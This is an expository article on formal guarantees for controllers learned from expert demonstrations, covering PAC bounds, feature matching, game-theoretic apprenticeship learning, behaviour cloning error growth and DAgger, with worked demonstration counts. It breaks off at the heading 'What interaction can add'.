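# Formal guarantees for policies learned from expert demonstrations in safety-critical control, and what they cost

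## What a guarantee for a policy learned from demonstrations says

Imitation learning is a family of methods for building a controller, such as one for a car or robot arm, from recordings of an expert doing the task. Engineers want such methods because it can be hard to specify how a controller should balance competing aims. In highway driving, for example, a driver keeps a safe distance, stays off the curb and away from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng (2004) listed these aims in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and admitted that, although they were competent drivers, they could not confidently specify how to weigh them against each other. Engineers who try usually end up adjusting the weights by hand until the behaviour looks right. Demonstrating the task is much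 easier, and it is how people teach teenagers to drive.

A formal guarantee is a theorem about how the learned controller will perform, given a certain number of expert demonstrations and a list of assumptions. It is easy to read too much into these theorems because their key terms ("probably", "worst case", "regret") have several meanings in the literature.

### The setting, and four ways to learn

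At each time step the system is in a *state*, such as the positions and speeds of the car and its neighbours. The controller picks an *action*, such as steering to the left lane. The *dynamics* of the system then determine, usually with some randomness, which state comes next. A *reward* is a number that scores each state or each action taken in it, and the *return* is the total reward over one run of the task. The *horizon* is the number of steps in a run. Many papers multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ is below 1. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the return always lies between −100 and 100. A *policy* is the rule that maps what the system observes to an action, and a *demonstration* is one recorded run of the expert. The expert is often a person but can also be an existing controller, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out in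 *Principles of Robot Autonomy*.

*Behaviour cloning* uses supervised learning to fit a policy to the recorded states and actions. It doesn't produce a reward function, and the learner never has to drive during training.

*Apprenticeship learning* uses the recordings, a list of features that might matter (collisions, lane position), and a model or simulator of the road. It finds a reward under which the expert beats every policy found so far, computes a good policy for that reward, and repeats until the policy's average features are close to the expert's. Finding the reward is called *inverse reinforcement learning*, and the reward may be wrong even when the final policy is good. Gammelli and colleagues compare cloning and inverse reinforcement learning using the example of a car that must cross a city quickly. Cloning might learn to turn right at a particular intersection, which doesn't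 help at intersections the expert never visited, while inverse reinforcement learning might learn a preference for roads with fewer stop signs.

*Interactive imitation* requires the expert to be available during training. The learner controls the system, the expert labels the states it visits with the action he or she would have taken there, and the algorithm retrains on all the data collected so far. The best-known version is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation.

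*Active querying* lets the algorithm choose which situation the expert should demonstrate next. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025), the algorithm starts with a prior belief about the expert's reward, requests a demonstration from the starting state it expects to be most informative, and updates the belief. It returns a policy and a more precise belief about the reward.

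### Taking a PAC guarantee apart

Under a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, the loss is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

The number ε quantifies the "approximately" by measuring how much return the learned policy gives up, on average over runs. Interpreting it requires knowing the scale of the return. An ε of 1 is small if returns range over 200 units, but useless if they range from 0 to 1. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) makes the scale explicit by setting the range of a run's total reward from 0 to R and including R in its bounds.

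The "probably" in the guarantee refers to δ, which is an upper limit on the chance that training produces a policy that misses the target ε. People often misread it as the chance of a crash. If δ = 0.05 and many teams each train a policy on their own new set of demonstrations from the same expert, on average at most one team in twenty will get a policy that misses ε. The theorem doesn't let a team check whether its own policy missed, and it doesn't limit how bad such a policy can be. Lowering δ takes relatively few extra demonstrations, because the bounds of both Abbeel and Ng and Foster and colleagues depend on it only logarithmically, so most of the demonstrations are needed to lower ε.

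That reading applies only when the probability is over the random draw of demonstrations. Bajgar and colleagues hold the demonstrations fixed and take the probability over the reward, because what the expert wants remains uncertain. Their 1 − δ is therefore a degree of belief. It depends on the prior and on a model of a noisy expert who picks better actions more often, with a noise level that the algorithm knows in advance. If the real expert errs in some other way, a stated 95% may be too high. A guarantee over the draw of demonstrations doesn't need a prior, but it describes the training procedure over many hypothetical repetitions, and many engineers would rather know about the one policy they have.

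Three assumptions sit underneath most of these theorems.

The guarantee assumes that the demonstrations are independent. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state formally that each demonstration is a separate draw from the distribution of runs that the expert's policy produces. A demonstration is a whole run. The steps within a run depend on each other, so one long recording doesn't count as many short ones. In Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, the expert drove for two minutes in a simulator that ran at ten steps a second. This produced 1,200 samples but only one demonstration for the purposes of their theorem, which gives no useful guarantee from a single demonstration. The evidence for the experiment's success is that Abbeel and Ng watched the learned cars and found that they drove in the right style.

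The guarantee assumes that the expert's policy is one of the policies the learner can choose from, which Foster and colleagues call realizability. If the expert uses the rear-view mirror but every available policy ignores it, more demonstrations can only bring the learner closer to the best imitation that ignores the mirror. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove bounds for this "misspecified" case, but their bounds measure only the error beyond that of the best policy in the class, and more demonstrations don't reduce that policy's error. Abbeel and Ng instead assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of the listed features. If the sum is slightly off, their guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest error.

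The guarantee assumes that deployment has the same dynamics and the same mix of starting situations as training, so a theorem proved for dry roads does not apply to wet ones. Compounding error is a separate problem that arises even when the road is unchanged. A cloned policy's small mistakes carry it into states the expert never visited, where it makes more mistakes. A theorem about behaviour cloning has to account for this.

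### The expert's mistakes come along

A learned policy's loss depends on whether it is compared with the expert or with the best possible policy. If J is the expected return of a policy, the *imitation gap* is J(expert) − J(learned) and *regret* is J(best possible) − J(learned). Regret exceeds the imitation gap by J(best possible) − J(expert), the expert's own shortfall, which remains even if the learner closes the imitation gap. Papers use these names inconsistently. Foster and colleagues use "regret" for the distance to the expert, and stress that their expert can be any policy, not necessarily an optimal one. Bajgar and colleagues use "regret" for the distance to the optimum.

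The *failure rate* is the share of runs in which a named event, such as a collision, occurs. A bound on the imitation gap does not by itself bound the failure rate. Suppose a crash lowers the return by 100 units and the policy otherwise drives exactly like the expert. A gap of at most 0.1 then allows at most one extra crash per thousand runs. But if the policy also drives a bit faster and gains one extra unit per run, it can crash ten more times per thousand runs than the expert with no imitation gap.

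Abbeel and Ng meant their driving experiment to show that their method could learn any style, but in effect it also shows a learned policy inheriting the expert's mistakes. One of them drove in five styles, including "nasty" (hit as many cars as possible) and "middle lane" (stay in the middle lane and hit any car in the way). The nasty expert was in collision for 11.7% of the time steps and the learned policy for 13.3%, while the middle-lane figures were 6.0% and 5.4%. Both policies are successful imitations. In the "nice" style, the expert never collided and the learned policy was in collision for 0.01% of the time steps. That average is very close to the expert's, but at ten steps a second it means one time step in collision roughly every quarter of an hour.

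In principle, a policy with a regret bound can outperform the expert it learned from. Bajgar and colleagues' method can do this because it treats the expert's odd actions as noise around a sensible goal and then pursues the goal without the noise. This only works when the odd actions are mistakes. If a driver is trying to hit other cars, a learner that correctly infers the driver's reward will get better at hitting them.

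### Three meanings of "worst case"

Because the expert's true reward is unknown, some guarantees hold in the worst case *over reward functions*, meaning that they cover every reward in some class at once. The theorem of Abbeel and Ng is of this type. From one set of demonstrations, it gives one policy whose gap from the expert is at most ε, whichever weights on the features are the true ones. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) builds the same idea into a game in which an adversary chooses the measure by which learner and expert differ. Under such a guarantee, a policy can't make up for extra crashes with extra speed, as the faster car above did, because one of the allowed rewards puts all its weight on collisions.

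The guarantee is still about averages, whereas a worst case *over individual runs* concerns how badly a single trip can go, or how badly the worst 1% of trips go on average (the tail risk). Bajgar and colleagues write that maximising expected return may not be enough in safety-critical domains, and ask for a "reliable" policy that performs well with high probability. But they still define performance as expected return, averaged over starting states and random transitions, and the high probability refers to the unknown reward. A policy can be "reliable" in this sense and still have occasional terrible runs.

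A guarantee can also cover the worst case *over states or environments*. For states, it can require that the policy lose little in every state. Bajgar and colleagues aim for this in one of their methods, which targets the loss from the policy's choice of action in each state separately, and they note that the resulting policy is robust to a change in where runs begin. For environments, the theorem has to hold for every set of dynamics in some class. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) gives a small example of how bad the worst environment can be. Two environments produce identical expert recordings, even with infinitely many demonstrations, and differ only in which action is right at a state missing from those recordings. The offline learners that the paper considers reach that state half the time. Whatever probabilities such a learner gives to the two actions there, its loss at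 that state averages one half across the two environments, so it is at least one half in at least one of them.

A guarantee for every environment in a class still assumes that the learner trains and deploys in the same environment. It does not cover training in one environment and deploying in another, even if both belong to the class.

A made-up example shows how the three differ. Each trip has two features, whether the car crashed and what share of the route it completed. The true reward can be any weighted sum of these features, as long as the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The expert never crashes and always completes the route, and ε is 0.01.

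- A car that arrives every time, but crashes on arrival in one trip out of a thousand, at random and in any weather, has a gap of at most 0.001 under every reward in the class. It also stays within ε in sunshine and in rain taken separately. In the worst case over runs it fails, since some trips end in a crash.
- Now move all the crashes into the rain. If one trip in 500 is wet and the car crashes in half of the wet trips, the overall crash rate is still one in a thousand, and the guarantee over rewards still holds. On a rainy day the car is a coin toss.
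- A car that pulls onto the shoulder and stays there never crashes, in any run or any weather. Under a reward that counts only collisions it is perfect. Under a reward that counts only arriving, its gap is 1, the largest possible, so it fails in the worst case over rewards.

### Demonstrations and trials

All the guarantees so far draw on demonstrations, which are runs where the *expert* acts and the policy learns from the result. A *trial* is a run where the trained policy acts by itself, and it serves only as evidence about that policy. Because both are counted in runs, it is easy to confuse the number of demonstrations with the number of trials.

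Demonstrations take up the expert's time and support a statement about the policy relative to the expert. If its assumptions hold, that statement is valid before the policy has driven at all. Trials support a direct statement about the failure rate of one particular policy. They require no assumption about the expert or about what the learner can represent, but the policy must stay fixed and the runs must be independent and take place under the conditions of deployment. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, point out that real attempts use up time, equipment, energy and often people to supervise and reset the robot, and that a failed attempt may break something.

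Testing the policy on recordings set aside from training measures how well it predicts the expert's next action in states the expert reached. It doesn't test how the policy performs when its own actions determine which states come next. Gao and colleagues cite a comparison of six learning algorithms on eight manipulation tasks, in which low error on held-out data did not guarantee success at the task, and they conclude that full runs of the task have to supplement held-out testing.

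In interactive imitation, the learner acts as it would in a trial, but the expert's labels go back into training, so those runs aren't independent evidence about the resulting policy. The same thing happens by accident when engineers watch a policy fail in testing, add the failure to the training set and retrain. The new policy may well be better, but the old policy's clean trials don't count towards its guarantee.

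## Matching the expert's average behaviour, and how many demonstrations that takes

An engineer may know which things matter in driving, such as collisions, lane position and speed, without knowing how the expert weighs them. A learner can still guarantee a small imitation gap by keeping its average on every item close to the expert's. Two drivers who crash equally often, keep the same average speed and spend the same time in each lane earn the same return, however those items are weighted. In 2004 Abbeel and Ng built an algorithm on this observation and proved how many demonstrations are enough for it.

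### Feature expectations

A *feature* is a number between 0 and 1 that describes the state, for example 1 if the car is in collision and 0 if it isn't. Write φ(s) for the list of all k feature values in state s. Abbeel and Ng write the true reward as w · φ(s), where the absolute values of the unknown weights w add up to at most 1. The *feature expectations* of a policy π are the discounted feature totals that it collects in an average run:

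μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

μ(π) is a list of k numbers. Its collision entry is the expected number of time steps in collision, with later steps counting for less. Since the reward at every step is w · φ(s), the expected return of π is w · μ(π), and nothing else about the policy affects it.

The bound on the imitation gap now takes one line. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|w · μ(expert) − w · μ(learned)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ · ‖μ(expert) − μ(learned)‖₂

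where ‖·‖₂ is ordinary Euclidean length. The length of w is never more than the sum of its absolute values, so it is at most 1. If the learned policy's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, the gap is at most ε for every allowed w.

Gammelli and colleagues give the same argument in their textbook, but they require the match to hold from each starting state, whereas Abbeel and Ng average over starting states. The stricter requirement rules out a car that fails only on rare wet days, which could still match the expert on average. The demonstration counts below apply only to matching on average.

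### The algorithm

Besides the demonstrations, the algorithm requires the system's dynamics and a planner that finds the best policy for any reward. The algorithm first estimates μ(expert) by averaging the discounted feature totals over the recorded runs, then proceeds as follows.

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin t.
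3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise plan the best policy for the reward with those weights, compute its feature expectations, add it to the collection, and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is the same optimisation problem as training a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to separate the expert's point from the points of the learned policies. Abbeel and Ng give a simpler version that replaces this step with a geometric projection, and it converged slightly faster in their tests.

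When the loop stops, under every allowed weighting at least one of the policies is no more than ε worse than the expert. Different weightings may favour different policies, so no single policy is guaranteed to be good. A person can look through the collection and choose one, as Abbeel and Ng did in their driving experiment after 30 iterations. Alternatively, the algorithm can mix the policies by drawing one at random at the start of each run and following it to the end. It sets the probabilities so that the mixture's feature expectations are within ε of the expert's. The guarantee then doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, but the mixture can match the expert's average behaviour without resembling the expert on any single run. If the expert always drives at a moderate speed, for example, a mixture of a very slow policy and a very fast one can have the same average speed.

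The first of the paper's two theorems limits the number of iterations to the order of

k/((1−γ)ε)² · log(k/((1−γ)ε))

With 20 features, γ = 0.99 and ε = 10, this comes to about 10,000 iterations, multiplied by an unstated constant. Each iteration requires solving a full planning problem, which takes computer time but none of the expert's time.

### How many demonstrations

The expert's time enters through the other theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns a policy within ε of the expert's return under every allowed reward if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

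m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ)

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that the average of m independent measurements, each within a known range, differs from the true mean by more than a given amount. Each demonstration supplies one measurement of each feature's discounted total, which lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). All k estimates must be accurate at once, and adding up their chances of failure produces the term log(2k/δ). The factor k in front arises because an error of e in each of k entries can make the Euclidean distance as large as e√k. Every entry must therefore be accurate to within ε/(2√k), since half of ε goes to the loop's stopping tolerance.

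With k = 20, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, the largest possible return is 100, and the formula gives about 27,000 demonstrations for ε = 10 and about 2.7 million for ε = 1. If each demonstration lasts two minutes, the looser target requires 900 hours of driving and the tighter one about ten years of continuous driving.

If one of the 20 features is collision, the true reward might put all its weight on that feature, so ε also limits the difference between the learned policy's expected discounted collisions and the expert's. Keeping that difference to one in a million requires ε = 10⁻⁶. The formula then gives about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ demonstrations, which would take about ten trillion years at two minutes each.

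This number is far too pessimistic. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of a measurement, so it has to allow for a collision total that is 0 in half the runs and 100 in the other half. A careful expert's total is 0 in almost every run, which makes its variance tiny. Bernstein's inequality, another standard result, uses the variance as well as the range. Suppose that a collision ends the run, so that the total is never above 1, and that the expert collides in one run in a million. To estimate this one feature to within one in a million, with the same logarithmic term as before, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 3.3 × 10¹² demonstrations and Bernstein's about 18 million. (The drop from 10¹⁸ to 10¹² comes from the smaller range and from looking at one feature instead of 20.)

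Making the target ten times stricter requires a hundred times as many demonstrations under Hoeffding's inequality, but only ten times as many under Bernstein's if the expert's own collision rate is also ten times lower. If the expert's collision rate stays fixed, say at one in a thousand runs, the variance doesn't shrink as the target gets stricter, so Bernstein's inequality also requires a hundred times as many.

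Even 18 million demonstrations only establish how often the expert collides. The algorithm computes the learned policy's collision rate from its model of the dynamics. If the model's estimate of the collision risk is off by more than one in a million, the guarantee fails no matter how many demonstrations there are.

### The gridworld experiment

In practice the algorithm can need far fewer demonstrations than the theorem requires. Abbeel and Ng tested it on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions with one feature for each. About one region in ten carried a positive reward, of a random size hidden from the learner. Each move had a 30% chance of sending the agent in a random direction. With 64 features, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 100,000 demonstrations for ε = 10. In the experiment, a few demonstrations were enough to bring the learner close to the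 expert's return. Even fewer were needed when the learner was given the locations of the rewarded regions.

Of three simpler methods, one copied the expert's action in any cell where it had seen the expert, moved at random elsewhere, and needed many more demonstrations to reach the expert's return. The other two used a single rule per region and never reached it, because no such rule could express the expert's policy.

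The comparison favours the algorithm in two ways. The algorithm had the exact dynamics, which the simpler methods didn't use, and Abbeel and Ng scored the best policy in its collection, which a real user would have to identify without seeing the true reward. The task also contained no rare disasters, so the result isn't evidence that a few demonstrations would be enough to meet the one-in-a-million collision target.

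### Playing against the worst weights

The 2004 guarantee limits how much better than the expert the learned policy can be, as well as how much worse. Yet an engineer who lists collisions as a feature usually knows that they are bad, and nobody needs millions of recordings to learn it. In 2007 Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, found a way to use this knowledge. They code every feature so that more of it is better, which makes all the true weights non-negative, and scale the weights to add up to 1. The learner then plays a game against an opponent who sets the weights:

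v* = max over policies π, min over weights w, of [w · μ(π) − w · μ(expert)]

The learner picks a policy, which may be a mixture, and the opponent picks the weights under which that policy compares worst with the expert. The value of this game, v*, is never negative, because the best policy for any fixed weights does at least as well as the expert, and by von Neumann's minimax theorem the order of choosing does not matter. If some policy beats the expert on every feature, v* is positive, and that policy is better than the expert whatever the true weights are. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm's expected return is at least the expert's plus v* minus ε.

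To find such a policy, the algorithm starts with equal weights and plans the best policy for them. It then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy compares worst with the expert, and repeats. It returns an equal mixture of all the policies it found. The number of iterations grows with log k, whereas the 2004 bound grows with k log k.

Syed and Schapire compared their method with feature matching in a small driving simulator with three features, for collisions, leaving the road, and speed.

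| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road count per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Feature matching, from the fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Game method, from the fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Feature matching, from the bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Game method, from the bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Game method, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

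Feature matching reproduced both experts, including the one who was trying to hit cars and leave the road. The game method did better than either expert, but it still collided once every two seconds when it learned from the fast one, and it never collided when it had no expert. The fast demonstrations made it less safe because the true reward might depend only on speed, so the learner had to keep up with the expert, which in this traffic meant hitting cars.

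The method can beat the expert only if the engineer knows which features are good. An engineer who doesn't know can list every feature together with its negative, but then v* is zero and the method only matches the expert's average behaviour.

The bound on demonstrations also improves. Syed and Schapire require

m ≥ 2/(ε′(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ)

where ε′ is at most ε/3, and smaller once errors in planning and in the features are taken into account. Putting in ε/3 gives 18/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ), so the number of features now matters only through the logarithm. For ε = 10 and the same γ and δ as before, 20 features take about 12,000 demonstrations instead of 27,000, and 200 features take about 16,000 instead of 360,000. With fewer than nine features, the 2004 formula gives the smaller number.

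The reduction in demonstrations comes from the proof and doesn't depend on the game. Because the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, only the largest error in any one feature matters, so the proof doesn't need to use Euclidean distance. Syed and Schapire believe that the same argument works for the 2004 algorithm. The bound still grows as 1/ε², however, and still gives about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ demonstrations for the one-in-a-million collision target.

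### When the recordings don't show the actions

Both algorithms use only the features of the states the expert visits, not the actions the expert takes there. This is useful when actions are hard to record. A video of traffic, for example, shows how a car moves but not how its driver uses the wheel and pedals. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025) proves that in this setting no algorithm can avoid the 1/ε² dependence in general, even if it knows the dynamics and the expert is deterministic (always takes the same action in the same state).

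Their proof uses a task with two states, A and B. All actions have the same effect, except that one special action in A makes the system slightly more likely to stay there. In the first version of the task, the reward is in A and the expert always takes the special action. In the second, the reward is in B and the expert always takes a different action. The learner knows all this but sees only which states the expert visits. The expert spends slightly more than half its time in A in the first version and exactly half in the second. Telling the versions apart is like telling a slightly biased coin from a fair one, which takes a number of tosses inversely proportional to the square of the bias. The return lost by guessing wrong is proportional to the bias, so the number of expert samples must grow at least as fast as W²/((1−γ)²ε²), where W is a limit on the size of the reward weights. Moulin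 and colleagues also give an algorithm that reaches this rate up to logarithmic factors.

If the recordings included actions, a single recording would be enough to tell which version it was. More generally, a learner that copies a deterministic expert can only go wrong in states where it hasn't yet seen the expert act, and those states become rarer as demonstrations accumulate. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, show that with N demonstrations the imitation gap of such a learner shrinks as 1/N, up to a logarithmic factor. Reaching a gap of ε then takes on the order of 1/ε demonstrations, multiplied by the number of states and the square of the horizon. Halving ε doubles the number of demonstrations needed if the learner sees actions and quadruples it if the learner sees only features. However, the number needed for feature matching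 doesn't depend on the number of states, which is vast for a car.

Each sample in the 2025 result is a single moment drawn independently from the expert's behaviour, so samples can't be compared one for one with whole demonstrations. The result also doesn't rule out the savings on rare events, because the expert in the two-state task divides its time almost evenly between the states, where the variance is highest. For an expert who almost never collides, the variance is very low.

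### Missing features

If the expert slows down near schools and no feature records where the schools are, a policy can speed past every school, drive more slowly elsewhere, and still match the expert's average on every listed feature.

Syed and Schapire calculate that if the best weighted sum of the listed features misses the true reward by up to ε_R in some state, the guarantee loosens by 2ε_R/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, a reward that is off by 0.05 per step can lower the return by 10 units, as much as the entire ε in the example above that needs fewer demonstrations.

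Adding features shrinks this error. One feature for every combination of state and action can represent any reward, but k is then enormous. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, point out that choosing the features in advance is hard, and that many cost functions can explain the same behaviour. Their method starts from an engineer's rough guess at the cost function and penalises departures from it. This narrows the choice, but they aim for a policy that does at least as well as the expert under the *learned* cost function, which needn't be the true one.

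### Unknown dynamics

Feature matching also requires knowing the dynamics, because the planner has to compute feature expectations for policies nobody has run. Moulin and colleagues prove that more recordings can't replace this knowledge if they contain only features. Even exact data on how often the expert visits each state doesn't show which actions lead there, so the learner has to try actions in practice runs. The number of practice runs grows at least as fast as d/((1−γ)²ε²), where d is the number of features in their model of the system. If the recordings include the expert's actions, the learner can copy them without practice runs.

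Abbeel and Ng's autonomous helicopter first crashed while a human pilot was exploring its limits. The pilot moved the control sticks through their extreme positions, and the rotor head broke apart in mid-air. Earlier algorithms with guarantees explored in a similar way, by steering towards the parts of the system they had the least data on. *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2005) shows that deliberate exploration is unnecessary if an expert first demonstrates the task, assuming that the reward is known and the recordings include the expert's actions.

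1. Record the expert and measure the average return.
2. Fit a model of the dynamics to all the data collected so far.
3. Plan a near-optimal policy in that model.
4. Run the policy on the real system several times. If its average return is no more than α/2 below the expert's, stop. Otherwise add these runs to the data and go back to step 2.

The loop has to end because, with enough demonstrations, the model predicts the expert's return correctly. The planner could have chosen the expert's policy, so the policy it does choose must have a predicted return at least about as high. If that policy does much worse in reality, it must have reached situations that the model predicts wrongly, and the failed runs supply data about those situations. This can happen only a limited number of times before the model is accurate everywhere that matters. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy's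 return is within α of the expert's.

For systems with finitely many states, the paper gives an explicit count. It suffices to have

4096·|S|³·|A|·H⁵·R³/α³ · log(256·H²·R·|S|³·|A|/(αδ))

demonstrations, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the horizon and R is the largest reward per step. A toy system with 100 states, 5 actions, a horizon of 100 and rewards of at most 1 would take about 6 × 10¹⁸ demonstrations to come within 10 units of the expert. The value of the theorem is that it explains why the loop works, since nobody could use that figure to plan a project.

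The theorem also limits how many attempts fail, but not how badly. Abbeel and Ng argue that policies that try to do the task well tend to be gentler than policies that explore. They report that none of the many dozens they flew deliberately jerked the helicopter about as the pilot had, but this is experience with only one machine. In the proof, every failed policy must reach a situation that the model gets wrong, and on a real helicopter the failure could be a crash.

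Syed and Schapire sketch a more cautious approach that also applies when the reward is unknown. They fit the dynamics only for the states and actions that the expert visited often, and assume that everything else leads to a "dead state". The learner then has a reason to stay where the expert has been, and it doesn't need to practise. The number of demonstrations again grows with the cube of the number of states and the cube of 1/ε.

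## Copying actions, and how error grows with the length of the task

Behaviour cloning requires neither a model of the dynamics nor practice runs, but its errors can compound. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the loss from a small rate of copying mistakes can grow with the square of the length of the task.

### The quadratic bound

Suppose the expert is deterministic and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, so a run of H steps earns at most H. Let p be the policy's mistake rate, the share of steps in the expert's runs at which the policy would choose a different action. Engineers can estimate p from recordings of the expert that were not used in training.

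1. Up to its first mistake, the policy visits the same states as the expert.
2. The chance that a run contains a mistake is therefore at most Hp, the sum of the chances at each of the H steps.
3. After a mistake, the policy may be in a state that no recording covers. Nothing limits what it does there, so it can lose up to H.

Multiplying the chance of a mistake by the largest possible loss gives

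imitation gap ≤ Hp · H = H²p

An example with three states (junction, road and ditch) reaches this limit. A car starts at the junction, where a right turn leads to the road and a left turn leads into the ditch. In the ditch, reversing puts the car back on the road, and any other action leaves it there. Each step that ends on the road gives a reward of 1. The expert always turns right and stays on the road.

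The cloned policy drives perfectly on the road, but in a share q of its runs it turns left at the junction and ends up in the ditch. No recording shows the ditch, so the policy never learns to reverse out of it, and one wrong turn loses the whole run. The gap is therefore qH. The junction is one of the H steps in each recording, so the mistake rate per step is p = q/H, and the gap equals H²p.

With a mistake rate of one in 10,000 and a horizon of 100 steps, the car ends up in the ditch in 1% of runs and the gap is 1 unit out of 100. Increasing the horizon to 1,000 steps raises these figures to 10% of runs and 100 units out of 1,000, although the policy still predicts 99.99% of the expert's actions correctly.

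### Letting the expert correct the learner

The cloned policy can't get out of the ditch because the expert never demonstrated how. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) presents DAgger, an interactive algorithm that collects the missing examples by having the expert label the states that the learner reaches. DAgger trains the first policy on ordinary demonstrations, runs a set number of rounds of driving, labelling and retraining, and then keeps the policy that does best in validation.

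The expert can take the controls for some steps in early rounds, because the first policies may make many mistakes and reach states that later policies never visit.

DAgger makes the mistake rate small in the states that the *learner* visits. Call this rate p′. What a mistake costs then depends on *recoverability*, the largest loss of expected return that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Write μ for this loss. To bound the gap, compare a run in which the learner drives for t steps and the expert finishes with a run in which the expert takes over one step earlier. The two differ in a single decision, which costs at most μ if it is wrong. Adding up these differences over all H steps gives

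imitation gap ≤ μHp′

In the junction example, an expert who takes over in the ditch reverses at once, so a wrong turn adds 1 unit of cost and μ = 1. With p′ at one in 10,000, the bound is 0.01 units for 100 steps and 0.1 units for 1,000, so it grows tenfold instead of a hundredfold. If the ditch is too steep to leave, μ equals H and the bound is quadratic again. Ross and colleagues point out that μ stays small when the expert can get back to familiar states within a few steps. The expert can't recover this way from a serious collision, so the bound improves least for the mistakes that matter most for safety.

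### What interaction costs

The car has to drive into the ditch before the expert can label it. Letting an imperfect policy act until it reaches unfamiliar states may be unsafe on a road or a real robot. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) give safety and the computation required as reasons to interact as little as possible.

With a limited number of runs per round, the original theorem for DAgger requires a number of rounds that grows as μ²H² · log(1/δ). For μ = 1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 30,000 rounds at a horizon of H = 100 and 3 million at H = 1,000, times an unstated constant. Ross and colleagues expect that a finer analysis would replace H² with roughly H. The guarantee covers the best policy found, or one drawn at random from the sequence, and doesn't limit how badly any particular earlier policy performs.

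The runs are safer when a safety driver takes over often. But the theorem requires the expert's average share of the driving to shrink towards zero over the rounds, because the data must come from states that the policy reaches by itself.

### Counting whole runs instead of steps

In 2024 Foster and colleagues showed that the error from cloning often doesn't grow quadratically. The standard analysis bounds the mistake rate per step, then multiplies that bound by H, because a mistake can happen at any step, and by the largest possible loss. In the junction example, finding the rate per step divides the share of bad runs by H, and the next calculation multiplies it by H again. It is better to bound the share of bad runs directly.

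The argument is short if all policies are deterministic and the cloned policy reproduces every recorded action. Let M be the number of policies the learner can choose from, one of which is the expert's, and N the number of demonstrations. Take a policy that disagrees with the expert somewhere in more than a share q of runs. The chance that it agrees with all N demonstrations is at most (1 − q)ᴺ, which is less than e^(−qN). The chance that any such policy agrees with them all is at most M times as large. Setting this to δ gives

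q = log(M/δ)/N

With probability at least 1 − δ, the cloned policy therefore disagrees with the expert in at most this share of runs. The share is the same whether the expert or the learner is in control, because both visit the same states up to the first disagreement. A run without disagreement has the same return as the expert's. If R is the maximum return of a run, the imitation gap is at most R · log(M/δ)/N.

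With a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, about 1,700 demonstrations are enough for the policy to match the expert at every step in 99% of runs. This holds for runs of 100 steps and for runs of 1,000.

Real policies often output probabilities, and training rarely fits every action. Foster and colleagues therefore analyse cloning with the *logarithmic loss*. At each step the penalty is log(1/P), where P is the probability that the policy gave to the expert's action. Adding these penalties over a run gives the log of 1 over the probability of the entire recorded sequence of actions. Minimising the total picks the policy under which the recorded runs, taken whole, are most probable. For a deterministic expert, the resulting bound is

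imitation gap ≤ 8R · log(2M/δ)/N

In the same example, this requires about 14,000 demonstrations for a gap of 1% of R. If training stops a little short of the best fit, the bound weakens but doesn't gain a factor of H, as it would if cloning simply counted mistakes.

R and M can still depend on the horizon. The table leaves out constants and δ. M₁ is the number of rules available at any one step, and the brackets show how much each bound grows when the horizon increases from 100 to 1,000.

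| Reward | One rule shared by all steps | A separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Return at most R, whatever the horizon | R · log M / N (no growth) | H · R · log M₁ / N (10 times) |
| Up to 1 unit per step | H · log M / N (10 times) | H² · log M₁ / N (100 times) |

Using a separate rule for each step leads to a larger error because the learner has to learn H rules. The rate that Rajaraman and colleagues proved, which grows with the square of the horizon, belongs in the bottom right corner of the table. The middle column applies to most practical controllers, because they use the same network at every step.

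These bounds are more useful for showing how the number of demonstrations needed scales than for predicting how many a project will take. A small network with 5,000 weights of 32 bits each can represent up to 2^160,000 policies. For that many policies, the log-loss bound gives about 89 million demonstrations for a gap of 1% of R.

### What interaction can add

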